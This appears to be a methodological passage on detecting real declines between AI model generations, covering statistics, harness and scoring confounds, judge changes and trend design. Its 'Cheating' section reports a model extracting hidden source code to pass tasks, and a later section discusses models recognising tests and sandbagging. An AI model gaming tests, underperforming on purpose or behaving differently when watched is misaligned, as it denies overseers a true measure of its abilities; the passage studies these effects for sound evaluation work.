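Each further attempt on an item helps less than the one before. In Miller's example, where pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per item cut the variance of a model's average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts cuts it by more than two-thirds. After the first few attempts, new items are usually a better use of the budget.

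Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model under test. If a model's pass probabilities on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, its average score is 67%. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, which is right on 75% of the questions.

Finding out which items changed takes far more attempts than measuring the average. If an old model passes an item on 9 of 10 attempts and the new one passes it on 6 of 10, a gap that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time. With the same pass rates over 50 attempts each (45 passes against 30), it would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

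### Testing hundreds of items at once

A 5% risk of a false alarm is acceptable for one item but not for a whole benchmark. If a designer tests 500 unchanged items at that threshold, about 25 will seem to have changed. The designer can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items.

The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the items from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. With 500 items and a 5% limit, the smallest *p*-value must be at most 0.0001, the second smallest at most 0.0002, and so on. The designer finds the last item in the ranking that meets its limit and flags it along with every item ranked before it. The item with 45 and 30 passes out of 50 would be flagged if about ten other items had results at least as strong.

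A label-permutation check tests the complete procedure. For each item, the designer pools the results of both models, say 50 from each, and randomly relabels half of the 100 as "old" and half as "new", so any difference between the halves is due to chance. The designer then reruns the whole analysis and counts the items it flags, repeating the relabelling and analysis perhaps 1,000 times. The count from the true labels is convincing only if it is higher than nearly all of the counts from the random labels.

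### Three GPT models with 50 attempts per item

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, applied these methods to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 900 items, 50 times each, for 135,000 responses, and changed only the model's name in the requests. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

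Many familiar benchmarks would have been of little use. Before the main test, Xu and Wu ran each model ten times on 30 random items from each of 11 benchmarks. They then counted the informative items, meaning those that at least one model passed on between 10% and 90% of its attempts.

| Benchmark | Subject | Informative items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH hard | Mathematics | 70.0 |
| IFBench | Instructions | 56.7 |
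| OlymMATH | Mathematics | 53.3 |
| SuperGPQA | Knowledge | 43.3 |
| OlympiadBench | Mathematics | 36.7 |
| ComplexBench (unfinished) | Instructions | 36.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Knowledge | 26.7 |
| IFEval | Instructions | 26.7 |
| SuperGPQA hard | Knowledge | 23.3 |
| IFEval++ | Instructions | 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 6.7 |

Because the best benchmark was chosen for each subject, the results come from tests on which these models still vary. The share of changed items would probably be much lower on a test like MMLU-Pro.

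Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably changed if the change in its pass rate was still significant after false-discovery control and was at least 20 points.

| Models | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably better (% of items) | Reliably worse (% of items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
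| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 |

In the six comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items got reliably worse, and where it fell, between 6.7% and 10.7% got reliably better. The 20-point minimum has little effect on these shares. Lowering it to 10 points raises the share of SuperGPQA items that got worse between GPT-5.4 and Sol only from 4.8% to 5.0%.

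Random answering doesn't explain these changes. When Xu and Wu shuffled the labels 1,000 times, the procedure flagged no items in at least 95% of the shuffles in every comparison. But this check covers only the randomness of individual answers. The team tested the models one after another between 30 July and 13 August 2026 and didn't rerun any as a control. If OpenAI's service changed during that time, the change would look like a difference between models. The last three rows also reuse data from the first six, so they aren't independent evidence.

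### Strict and loose scoring

IFBench can score the same response strictly or loosely. Loose scoring repeats each check after removing certain surface formatting, so a response can fail the strict check and pass the loose one only because of its formatting.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score (%) | 62.8 | 64.6 | 60.7 |
| Loose score (%) | 69.1 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Gap (points) | 6.3 | 5.1 | 9.0 |

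From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04, so nearly all of the decline came from formatting. The loss matters to a company whose software rejects a response with a stray line at the top, but a person reading the response might not notice it. Xu and Wu used strict scoring to count reliable changes, so some of the 13.3% of IFBench items that got worse may also have worsened only in formatting.

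### What a single attempt would have shown

Xu and Wu then drew one of the 50 attempts at random for each model and item to see what an ordinary evaluation would have found. One attempt per model cannot show a significant change on a single item, so the formal test detected none of the 457 reliable changes across the nine comparisons.

A designer who counted negative flips from single attempts would have found 175. About half of these (87) were reliable losses, 8 were items on which the new model had reliably improved, and the rest were unchanged or unclear. The designer would also have missed more than half of the reliable losses (115 of 202).

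Cacioli found a similar problem when comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. One attempt per item at temperature 0 missed 179 of 425 reliable changes (42%). It also flagged 329 items as changed, but 83 of those (25%) had not reliably changed according to the repeated tests. Those 83 false alarms were about 5% of the roughly 1,570 unchanged items, although the paper describes the 25% as the share of unchanged items that were falsely flagged.

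### Easy and hard questions

SuperGPQA labels its questions as easy, middle or hard, so Xu and Wu could compare progress at each level. The changes in the last column come from unrounded scores.

| Label | Items | GPT-5.4 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 156 | 64.0 | 72.4 | +8.4 |
| Middle | 204 | 69.8 | 72.6 | +2.7 |
| Hard | 140 | 53.2 | 53.3 | +0.1 |

This looks like relative narrowing by difficulty, and it is the paper's closest match to the pattern a narrowing benchmark is meant to detect. But the paper reports no test of the difference between 8.4 and 0.1. The table is also one of several breakdowns, including one by 13 academic disciplines, and with so many groups some large differences will appear by chance. GPT-5.4 did worse on the "easy" questions than on the "middle" ones, so the labels don't match actual difficulty for these models. On Omni-MATH,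 only two difficulty levels had more than a handful of problems, and their gains were similar, at 3.8 points for the easier level (61 problems) and 2.5 points for the harder one (32 problems).

Xu and Wu published the score of every response, so anyone can test whether the SuperGPQA difference is larger than chance would produce. Even if it is, the score on hard questions didn't fall, so there would be no absolute narrowing.

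### Llama and Qwen

Before Xu and Wu's study, Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, using ten attempts per question. The questions were MMLU-Pro items on physics, law, psychology and economics. To classify them, Cacioli adapted the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has improved by more than the error in their test. The index is the change in an item's pass rate divided by the standard error of that change. An item counts as reliably changed if its index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

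The average rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. Llama got reliably better on about 11% of all items and reliably worse on 10%, compared with 15% and 13% for Qwen. Both models always passed or always failed most of the remaining items. Excluding those items, Qwen improved on 47% and got worse on 39%.

The equivalent figures for Llama conflict, so the total share of changed items is uncertain. The paper's table lists 44.7% of the items as changed, but it also lists 33.7% as improving and 28.4% as getting worse, which adds up to 62.1%. The text uses 62.1% in one place, while the breakdown by difficulty and the figures for the full benchmark are consistent with 44.7%.

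The index also uses the same cut-off for every item, although chance affects items with middling pass rates more. For Llama, the cut-off was a change of 0.167, so a difference of two passes in ten attempts was enough to meet it. An unchanged item with a pass probability of 0.5 would meet it by chance about half the time. Cacioli acknowledges this simplification and reports that adjusting the cut-off for difficulty produced even more reliable changes. Xu and Wu's test avoids this problem by using the actual number of passes for each item.

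Cacioli's permutation check gives only limited support. Of Qwen's 560 changed items, 254 got worse, which is within the range expected by chance (up to 299), and 306 improved, which is just outside it. However, tossing a coin for the direction of each changed item would give almost exactly the same limit, so the check seems to test whether the changes favoured one direction, not whether the items changed at all. For Llama, both counts (321 and 270) exceeded the limit of 229, but that limit fits the lower total of 426 changed items, while the counts add up to the higher total of 591.

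An item's starting pass rate partly explains whether it improved or got worse. Among Llama items, 163 of those that started at 0.2 or less improved and none got worse, while 105 of those that started at 0.8 or more got worse and none improved. An item that a model always fails can only improve, and regression to the mean probably contributes too. These effects can't easily explain why Llama mainly lost physics questions and Qwen mainly lost law questions, which suggests that some of the changes came from training.

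### Detecting very small losses

With enough items, a paired test can find losses far too small for a user to notice. Kübler and colleagues compared models with compressed versions of themselves on up to 25,282 items. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 9.0% of items and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, a drop that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 times. Another version flipped 8.7% of items but lost no accuracy, so a large number of flips doesn't show that a model has got worse.

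The smallest loss that Kübler and colleagues emphasise, 0.3 points in a version of Llama 3.3 70B tested on 20,282 items, is less secure. They combined the benchmarks (six, or five for the 70B model) in three ways and flagged a version if any of the three tests had a *p*-value below 5%, which can raise the risk of a false alarm to as much as 15%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, they would have needed a *p*-value below about 1.7%, and the three here were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. A single paired test on that many items would detect a real loss of this size only about 65% of the time.

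They also suggest a way to run such tests on fewer items. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro, nearly half of the items had the same result every time. Leaving those items out would have kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed versions of the model. This works for compression because the new model is nearly a copy of the old one. But a new generation may completely lose an ability its predecessor had, so a designer looking for narrowing should keep the items that the old model always passes.

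### Predicting which items will get worse

A designer could save more if they could predict negative flips, the items that an old model answers correctly and a new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu tested this on six pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They tried signals such as each model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the two models' probabilities. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip above an item that stayed correct, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

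No signal reliably predicted in every setting which items a new model would lose. The old model's low confidence may predict losses because new models may lose the items their predecessors barely got right. In the five pairs of similar strength, it predicted losses fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84, but scored only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval. The new model's confidence did better on MMLU-Pro, at 0.82 to 0.85, but only among items that the old model was known to have answered correctly. Companies often don't know this for real requests, and without it the scores fell to 0.59 to 0.63.

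Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some negative flips but also discards correct answers from the new model. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail had a clear net gain, which was 1.8 points on HumanEval with a very small sample. They identified negative flips from one attempt per model, so some of the losses they tried to predict may have been chance differences that repeated attempts would remove.

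For now, then, a designer can't save money by testing only the items that look vulnerable.

### When losses on items amount to narrowing

These studies show that a new model gets worse at some items while it gets better at others. None shows that the model has narrowed, which would require the losses to be concentrated on edge cases.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 rare items and 500 matched common ones. If 40 items in each group get reliably worse and 40 get reliably better, the new model has exchanged some abilities for others, and its range is about as wide as before. If 60 rare items get worse and 10 improve, while 10 common items get worse and 60 improve, its competence has narrowed.

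The designer also has to account for each item's starting pass rate. An item with a pass probability of 0.95 can fall by up to 0.95 but rise by only 0.05, so in a group with many such items, reliable losses will outnumber reliable gains. Comparing rare and common items with similar starting pass rates removes most of this effect. To avoid selection bias, the designer can group items by their pass rates on half of the old model's attempts and use the other half to measure the change.

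Counting reliable losses can also miss narrowing that consists of small losses across many items. If the pass probability on each of 500 rare items falls from 0.80 to 0.75, a test with 50 attempts per item and a 20-point minimum will flag almost none of them. But the average across the 500 items falls by 5 points, which is more than ten times what chance would typically produce with that many attempts. The designer therefore needs the average change for rare and common items as well as the count of items that got worse.

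## Test settings and scoring rules that create or hide a decline

A statistically significant drop in a score does not prove that the model has lost an ability, because the test settings or scoring rules may have caused the drop. The best-known example dates from 2023, when OpenAI updated GPT-4.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports a test in which GPT-4 was asked whether each of 500 numbers, such as 17,077, was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version.

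Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". The models often listed possible divisors without dividing by them. On a test with only primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, and these scores are reversed on a test with only composites. A change in the default guess could therefore look like the loss of an ability that neither version had.

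Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called almost every number composite, which scores about 50% on a balanced test. The March version must have recognised many of the composites, because calling every number prime would also have scored 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, which are easier to recognise, and this may be why they saw no skill in either version.

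The model probably did change, but much less than the first figures suggested, and the change doesn't prove that it lost an ability. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but in the first test the June version's replies averaged 4 characters, compared with 821 in March. The June version may have stopped reasoning in response to that prompt even though it still could. A designer can check for this by balancing the correct answers and trying other prompts, such as one that asks for the remainder of each division.

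The same study tested programming with 50 easy problems and asked for "the code only". The share of replies that passed the tests exactly as written fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, because the June version put formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%. With only 50 problems, the improvement is uncertain, but there is no sign that the code got worse. Ignoring the instruction was still a fault for anyone whose software ran the replies directly, so a designer needs both figures, as with strict and loose scoring of IFBench.

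### Reasoning effort and the surrounding software

A harness is the software that gives a model its task, stores the history and carries out the model's actions. It can affect a score more than a change of model generation does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules the model has to discover, and the score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports results for one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

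| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Changing the reasoning effort shifted scores by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by almost nothing in the Provider Adapter. More effort didn't always help, since "none" beat "low" in the Standard harness. A designer therefore can't test a model at one effort level and predict its score at another by adjusting by a fixed amount.

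OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a harness can lower a model's score. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of deleting messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra showed an even larger gap.

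Comparing models in different harnesses can exaggerate a gain or hide a loss. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), Astra's 99.9% was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The gain within that harness was therefore 55 points, not 92.

An old harness that discards a model's reasoning can also create an apparent decline if the new generation depends more than its predecessor on keeping that reasoning. Running both models in both harnesses can check for this. METR re-estimated 14 models when it changed its evaluation software and tasks in January 2026.

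A change in the default reasoning effort can create a decline if the newer model's default is lower, or hide one if it is higher. Because "medium" may also mean different amounts of reasoning in two generations, a designer should run both models at several levels and record how much text each produces.

### Temperature, system prompts and tools

A low temperature can exaggerate a small change in a model's preferences. Suppose the chance that a model calls a prime number "prime" falls from 0.55 to 0.45. Over many attempts its score on primes falls by 10 points, but at temperature 0 it falls from 100% to 0%. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which could have enlarged the drop they saw. A low temperature can also hide a decline, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the most likely answer unchanged. Repeated attempts at the default temperature avoid both errors. A designer who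 changes the temperature should check that the answers become more or less varied as expected, because some services ignore the setting.

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction on length to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. A system prompt is the standing instructions that an application adds before the user's message. The new instruction told models to keep most final replies under 100 words and the text between steps under 25. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), weeks of internal testing had found no loss, but in a broader set of tests run later, the instruction lowered scores on one test by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

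The instruction was introduced on the same day as Opus 4.7. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code the week before and then tested Opus 4.7 there could have blamed the new model for an effect of the prompt. To prevent this, a designer can call both models directly through the developer's API with the same system prompt. If a decline appears, removing lines from the prompt one at a time can show whether one of the instructions caused it.

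Tools usually hide losses in what a model can do by itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where the model could run its own code, and Astra wrote a maze-solving program for a game that resembled a maze. A model that can run code can check whether 17,077 is prime without doing the arithmetic itself, and one with web search can look up a rare fact that its predecessor had stored. Users with the same tools may never notice such a loss. But to measure what the model itself can do, a designer has to test both generations with and without tools.

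### Limits on text, time and memory

Most tests limit how many tokens (word fragments) a model can write. If a new model reasons at greater length than its predecessor, a limit that suited the old model may cut off the new one's answers. Difficult items usually need the most reasoning, so the limit affects them first, and the result looks like competence narrowing. If the limit cuts off 15% of replies to difficult items and 1% to easy ones, it could create a difference of up to 14 points. The designer should count each model's unfinished replies and rerun both models with a higher limit.

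Time and memory limits can affect scores on tests that require a model to run programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing setup can move scores on such tests by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. Too little memory can make a correct solution crash, so a new model could appear worse just because it chooses programs that need more memory.

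For version 4.0 of the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench, its developers ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Most of the remaining errors were refusals and replies that exceeded the output limit.

### Faults in serving

Even with every setting fixed, a company can have technical faults that make an unchanged model give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September of that year:

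- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. The share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a faulty setting sometimes gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer, or obvious errors in code.
- **Missing words.** A change to the way the system selected words exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models.

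If a fault lowers the pass rate by 20 points on the requests it affects, a test run entirely in that worst hour would lose about 3.2 points on average. At the original rate of 0.8%, it would lose less than 0.2 points. The errors may also cluster, because later messages in an affected conversation usually went to the same wrong server. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

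Apart from the instruction to write less, Claude Code had two comparable problems in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March and restored it on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, once a session had been idle for over an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. An ordinary benchmark runs without such a pause, so it would probably miss this bug. The API was unaffected, so tests run there would have shown no decline.

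Serving faults usually create a decline in the model being tested, but a fault that lowered the old model's score in its original test can hide one. The designer should run both generations in alternation over several days and repeat a sample of items through another cloud provider, which may not have the same fault. The corrupted output, for example, didn't affect other companies' platforms. The designer can also compare the test dates with a public incident log such as Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), although a log won't include faults the company hasn't yet discovered.

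### Refusals and substitute models

Most scoring rules count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a more cautious model can appear less able. Refusals can also look like output narrowing. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. The March version answered 97.6% of them, but the June version answered 22.1% and often replied instead that it had no personal opinions. A program that counted this reply as an answer would record a sharp drop in the range of opinions.

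Leaving refusals out of the score can hide a decline, because a model that refuses the questions it would have got wrong will seem to improve. A designer should report each model's refusal rate, its score with refusals counted as failures, and both models' scores on the questions neither refused.

A safety filter may also send a request to another model, whose answer the designer then records under the new model's name. Suppose a filter does this for 10% of rare items and 1% of common ones, perhaps because the rare items include more questions about poisons. If the new model would have answered 80% of the redirected questions correctly and the substitute answers 50%, the score drops by 3 points on rare items and 0.3 on common ones, which looks like slight narrowing. A stronger substitute would hide a loss instead. The designer should save the model name returned with each reply and, if the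 service doesn't report substitutions, ask the company whether it makes them.

### When the judge changes

Many tests use a language model to grade open answers, and their designers may replace this judge when a newer model appears. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini whether to accept the same research papers. Acceptance rates were 52 and 53 percentage points lower with the later versions, on random samples of 183 and 60 papers. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers.

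But newer judges aren't always stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three open models and their successors score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of test cases, but not clearly stricter on a larger pool. Mistral-Small 3.2 wrote specific comments on each proposal but then gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Of the proposals it ranked in the top 30%, 59% were not in its predecessor's top 30%.

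If the old judge grades the old model and a new judge grades the new model, a stricter new judge creates a false decline and a more lenient one hides a real one. The simplest remedy is to have one judge grade both models' saved answers. For a test that runs for years, *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of human-graded answers. If the judge's scores on those answers shift, the judge has changed.

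Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judgements before switching judges. If the average score changes but the ranking of the answers doesn't, the designer can adjust the new scores. If the ranking changes, the designer has to regrade the old answers. If the new judge gives nearly every answer the same score, the designer shouldn't use it at all. Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, though the rule also gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of judges.

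Using one judge doesn't remove its biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that stronger judges still tend to favour longer answers. If a new model writes more, this preference could mask a loss of quality. People should therefore grade a sample too, without knowing which model wrote which answer.

### Cheating

A model may pass a test without doing the task, and its estimated ability then depends on how the designer counts that pass. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with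 the same basic harness.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating attempts as failures can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes overstates it. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

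The choice can also decide whether a successor seems better or worse. In this invented example, each model attempts 100 tasks.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved honestly | 55 | 50 | −5 |
| Cheated | 4 | 20 | +16 |
| Failed | 41 | 30 | −11 |
| Score if cheating counts as failure | 55% | 50% | −5 points |
| Score if cheating is left out | 57% | 62.5% | +5 points |
| Score if cheating counts as success | 59% | 70% | +11 points |

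To find out whether the new model has lost ability, the designer has to close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and rerun the affected tasks with both models. Clearer rules matter because, as METR notes, the prompt and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Until the rerun is done, the designer should report all three scores. Someone also has to read a sample of the passes, because undetected cheating counts as success under any scoring rule.

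### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or programming sessions, and asked which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial developer did best. Part of that trend may be due to model size, because the Anthropic series starts with the small Haiku and ends with the large Opus.

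Identifying a test when asked is different from detecting one unprompted, and neither proves that a model behaves differently during tests. A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions that it is being tested, but counting these mentions gives only a minimum for how often the model detects a test, since it can do so without writing it down.

If recognising a test does change a model's behaviour, it can hide a real decline or create an apparent one. A new model that follows instructions more carefully in tests than in real use would hide a decline. So would one that cheats because it recognises the task as artificial, if the designer counts the cheating as success. A new model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, would create an apparent decline. These effects matter most for a comparison when the newer generation recognises more tests than the older one,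 as it may well do.

A designer can write the same items in two forms, one like an exam question and one like a real request, with irrelevant details and a casual tone. If the new model does worse than the old one on only one form, the designer shouldn't treat the drop as a general loss of ability. The new model may be recognizing that it is being tested, or it may just be sensitive to wording. Asking separate copies of both models how test-like each item seems would help distinguish these explanations.

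### Identical settings or the best for each model

Designers can give every model the same settings or find the best settings for each. ARC Prize now reports results both ways. Its Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and its Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it.

Identical settings prevent one model from getting more help than another, but they can still favour one of them, for example if the harness discards reasoning that only the newer model depends on. OpenAI argues for the settings it uses in its own products because they better match real use. That is a good reason when the goal is to measure what customers can get from a model. But scores under those settings also depend on the surrounding software, so a better harness could hide a decline in the model itself.

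It is also harder to find each model's best settings fairly. A developer may have spent weeks tuning the new model and no time on the one it replaces, so the designer has to put equal effort into finding settings for both. Reporting the highest of several scores, such as Astra's 99.9%, brings back selection bias unless the designer chooses the settings on one set of items and reports the score on another.

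The most informative way to compare two generations is to combine the policies by running each model in both its own setup and the other's, as in these invented scores on rare items.

| | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 72% |
| New model | 64% | 80% |

The new model scores 6 points lower than the old model in the old setup and 8 points higher in the new setup. A company that can't change its software has a reason to keep the old model, while one that can adopt the new setup should upgrade. Neither result alone supports the claim that the new model has lost the ability to answer rare questions. That claim would be much stronger if the new model scored lower in both setups.

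## Establishing a trend over several generations: a worked design

A new model that does worse than its predecessor on rare items in every setup has probably lost some ability. But comparing two models can't show whether the lineage is declining, because the next generation may recover what this one lost. Establishing a trend requires comparing several generations that are similar in size, price and other respects.

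### How many generations make a trend

If release order made no difference, three different scores would be equally likely to appear in any of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Only one of these is a steady decline, so scores would fall steadily across three generations by chance one time in six.

This assumes that each score is unrelated to the one before. In practice a new model often reuses its predecessor's data and methods, so its score may start from its predecessor's and drift up or down. If both directions are equally likely, steady declines are more common than they would be with unrelated scores.

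| Generations | Chance of a steady decline if order doesn't matter | Chance if each step is equally likely to go up or down |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/24 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/120 | 1/16 |

Adding items doesn't change these figures. A test with a million items would measure three scores almost exactly, but they would still have a one-in-six chance of being in declining order.

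Adding lineages helps, because two unrelated lineages of three generations would both decline steadily by chance only one time in 36. Real lineages are not fully independent, since developers learn from one another's methods and models, so the chance is somewhat higher. A designer also has to report every lineage tested, because about three in every 20 lineages of three generations would decline steadily by chance.

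A decline can count as evidence even if it isn't perfectly steady. The Mann-Kendall test, described in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, compares every pair of results and counts how often the later one is higher or lower. With four generations, only an unbroken decline has a less than 5% probability of arising by chance (1/24, or 4.2%). With five, the probability stays below 5% even if the later result is higher in one of the ten pairs (5/120, also 4.2%).

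Researchers can easily overstate the evidence for a trend by counting measurements instead of models. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compared newer and older models on up to eight kinds of undesirable behaviour. The newer models scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons, and the paper calculates that chance would produce this about three times in 100,000. But the 30 comparisons come from only four changes of model, and a model's scores on related behaviours probably move together. Counting each change of model once gives four improvements out of four, which chance would produce one time in 16.

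*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating results from very few models as descriptions of those models only. Even a dozen models may be too few for standard formulas. According to *GYROval* (2026), tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time when the sample is 11 to 20 models.

### What else changes with the generation

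Successive models can differ in size, tier, price, training recipe and release date as well as generation. Size alone can have a large effect. In *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models simulate human behaviour, the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 28.6 points higher than the smallest, although both belong to the same generation. The effect is also hard to predict, since Gemma 3 models with 27 and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.3 points.

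Some comparisons of model size also compare different generations. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that the larger of two models from the same developer scored 8.7 points higher on average on medical multiple-choice questions. One of its pairs, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, spans two generations and differed by 18.7 points. DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which belong to the same generation, had the same score.

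If the mix of model tiers changes between generations, the average score can fall even when no tier's score does. In this invented example, a developer releases four models per generation, and each generation has more small models than the last.

| Generation | Small models | Score of each | Large models | Score of each | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 3 | 80% | 72.5% |
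| 2 | 2 | 52% | 2 | 82% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 54% | 1 | 84% | 61.5% |

Both tiers improve by 2 points per generation, but the average falls by 5.5. Separating tiers can also weaken an apparent trend, as it did in Parikh's census of one-word answers.

Many published series mix tiers. The six Gemini models that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested alternate between Flash and Pro, and their OpenAI series alternates between small and full-sized models (o1-mini, o1, o3-mini, o3, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4). Their statistical analysis of the Gemini models allows for differences in difficulty among 428 items, but it can't separate the effect of generation from that of tier because the series has only one model of each kind per generation.

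Price is a useful guide to tier, since developers rarely disclose the size of commercial models. But a price may fall because the developer has put a smaller model under the same name. A designer should record the price at release and treat a large cut as a possible change of tier.

A new training recipe can produce a single drop that looks like a trend. If five generations score 70%, 70%, 60%, 60% and 60%, a straight line fitted to the scores slopes downwards, but the only drop is between the second and third generations. Before looking at the scores, the designer should list known recipe changes, such as the introduction of reasoning, and then check whether a drop coincides with one of them.

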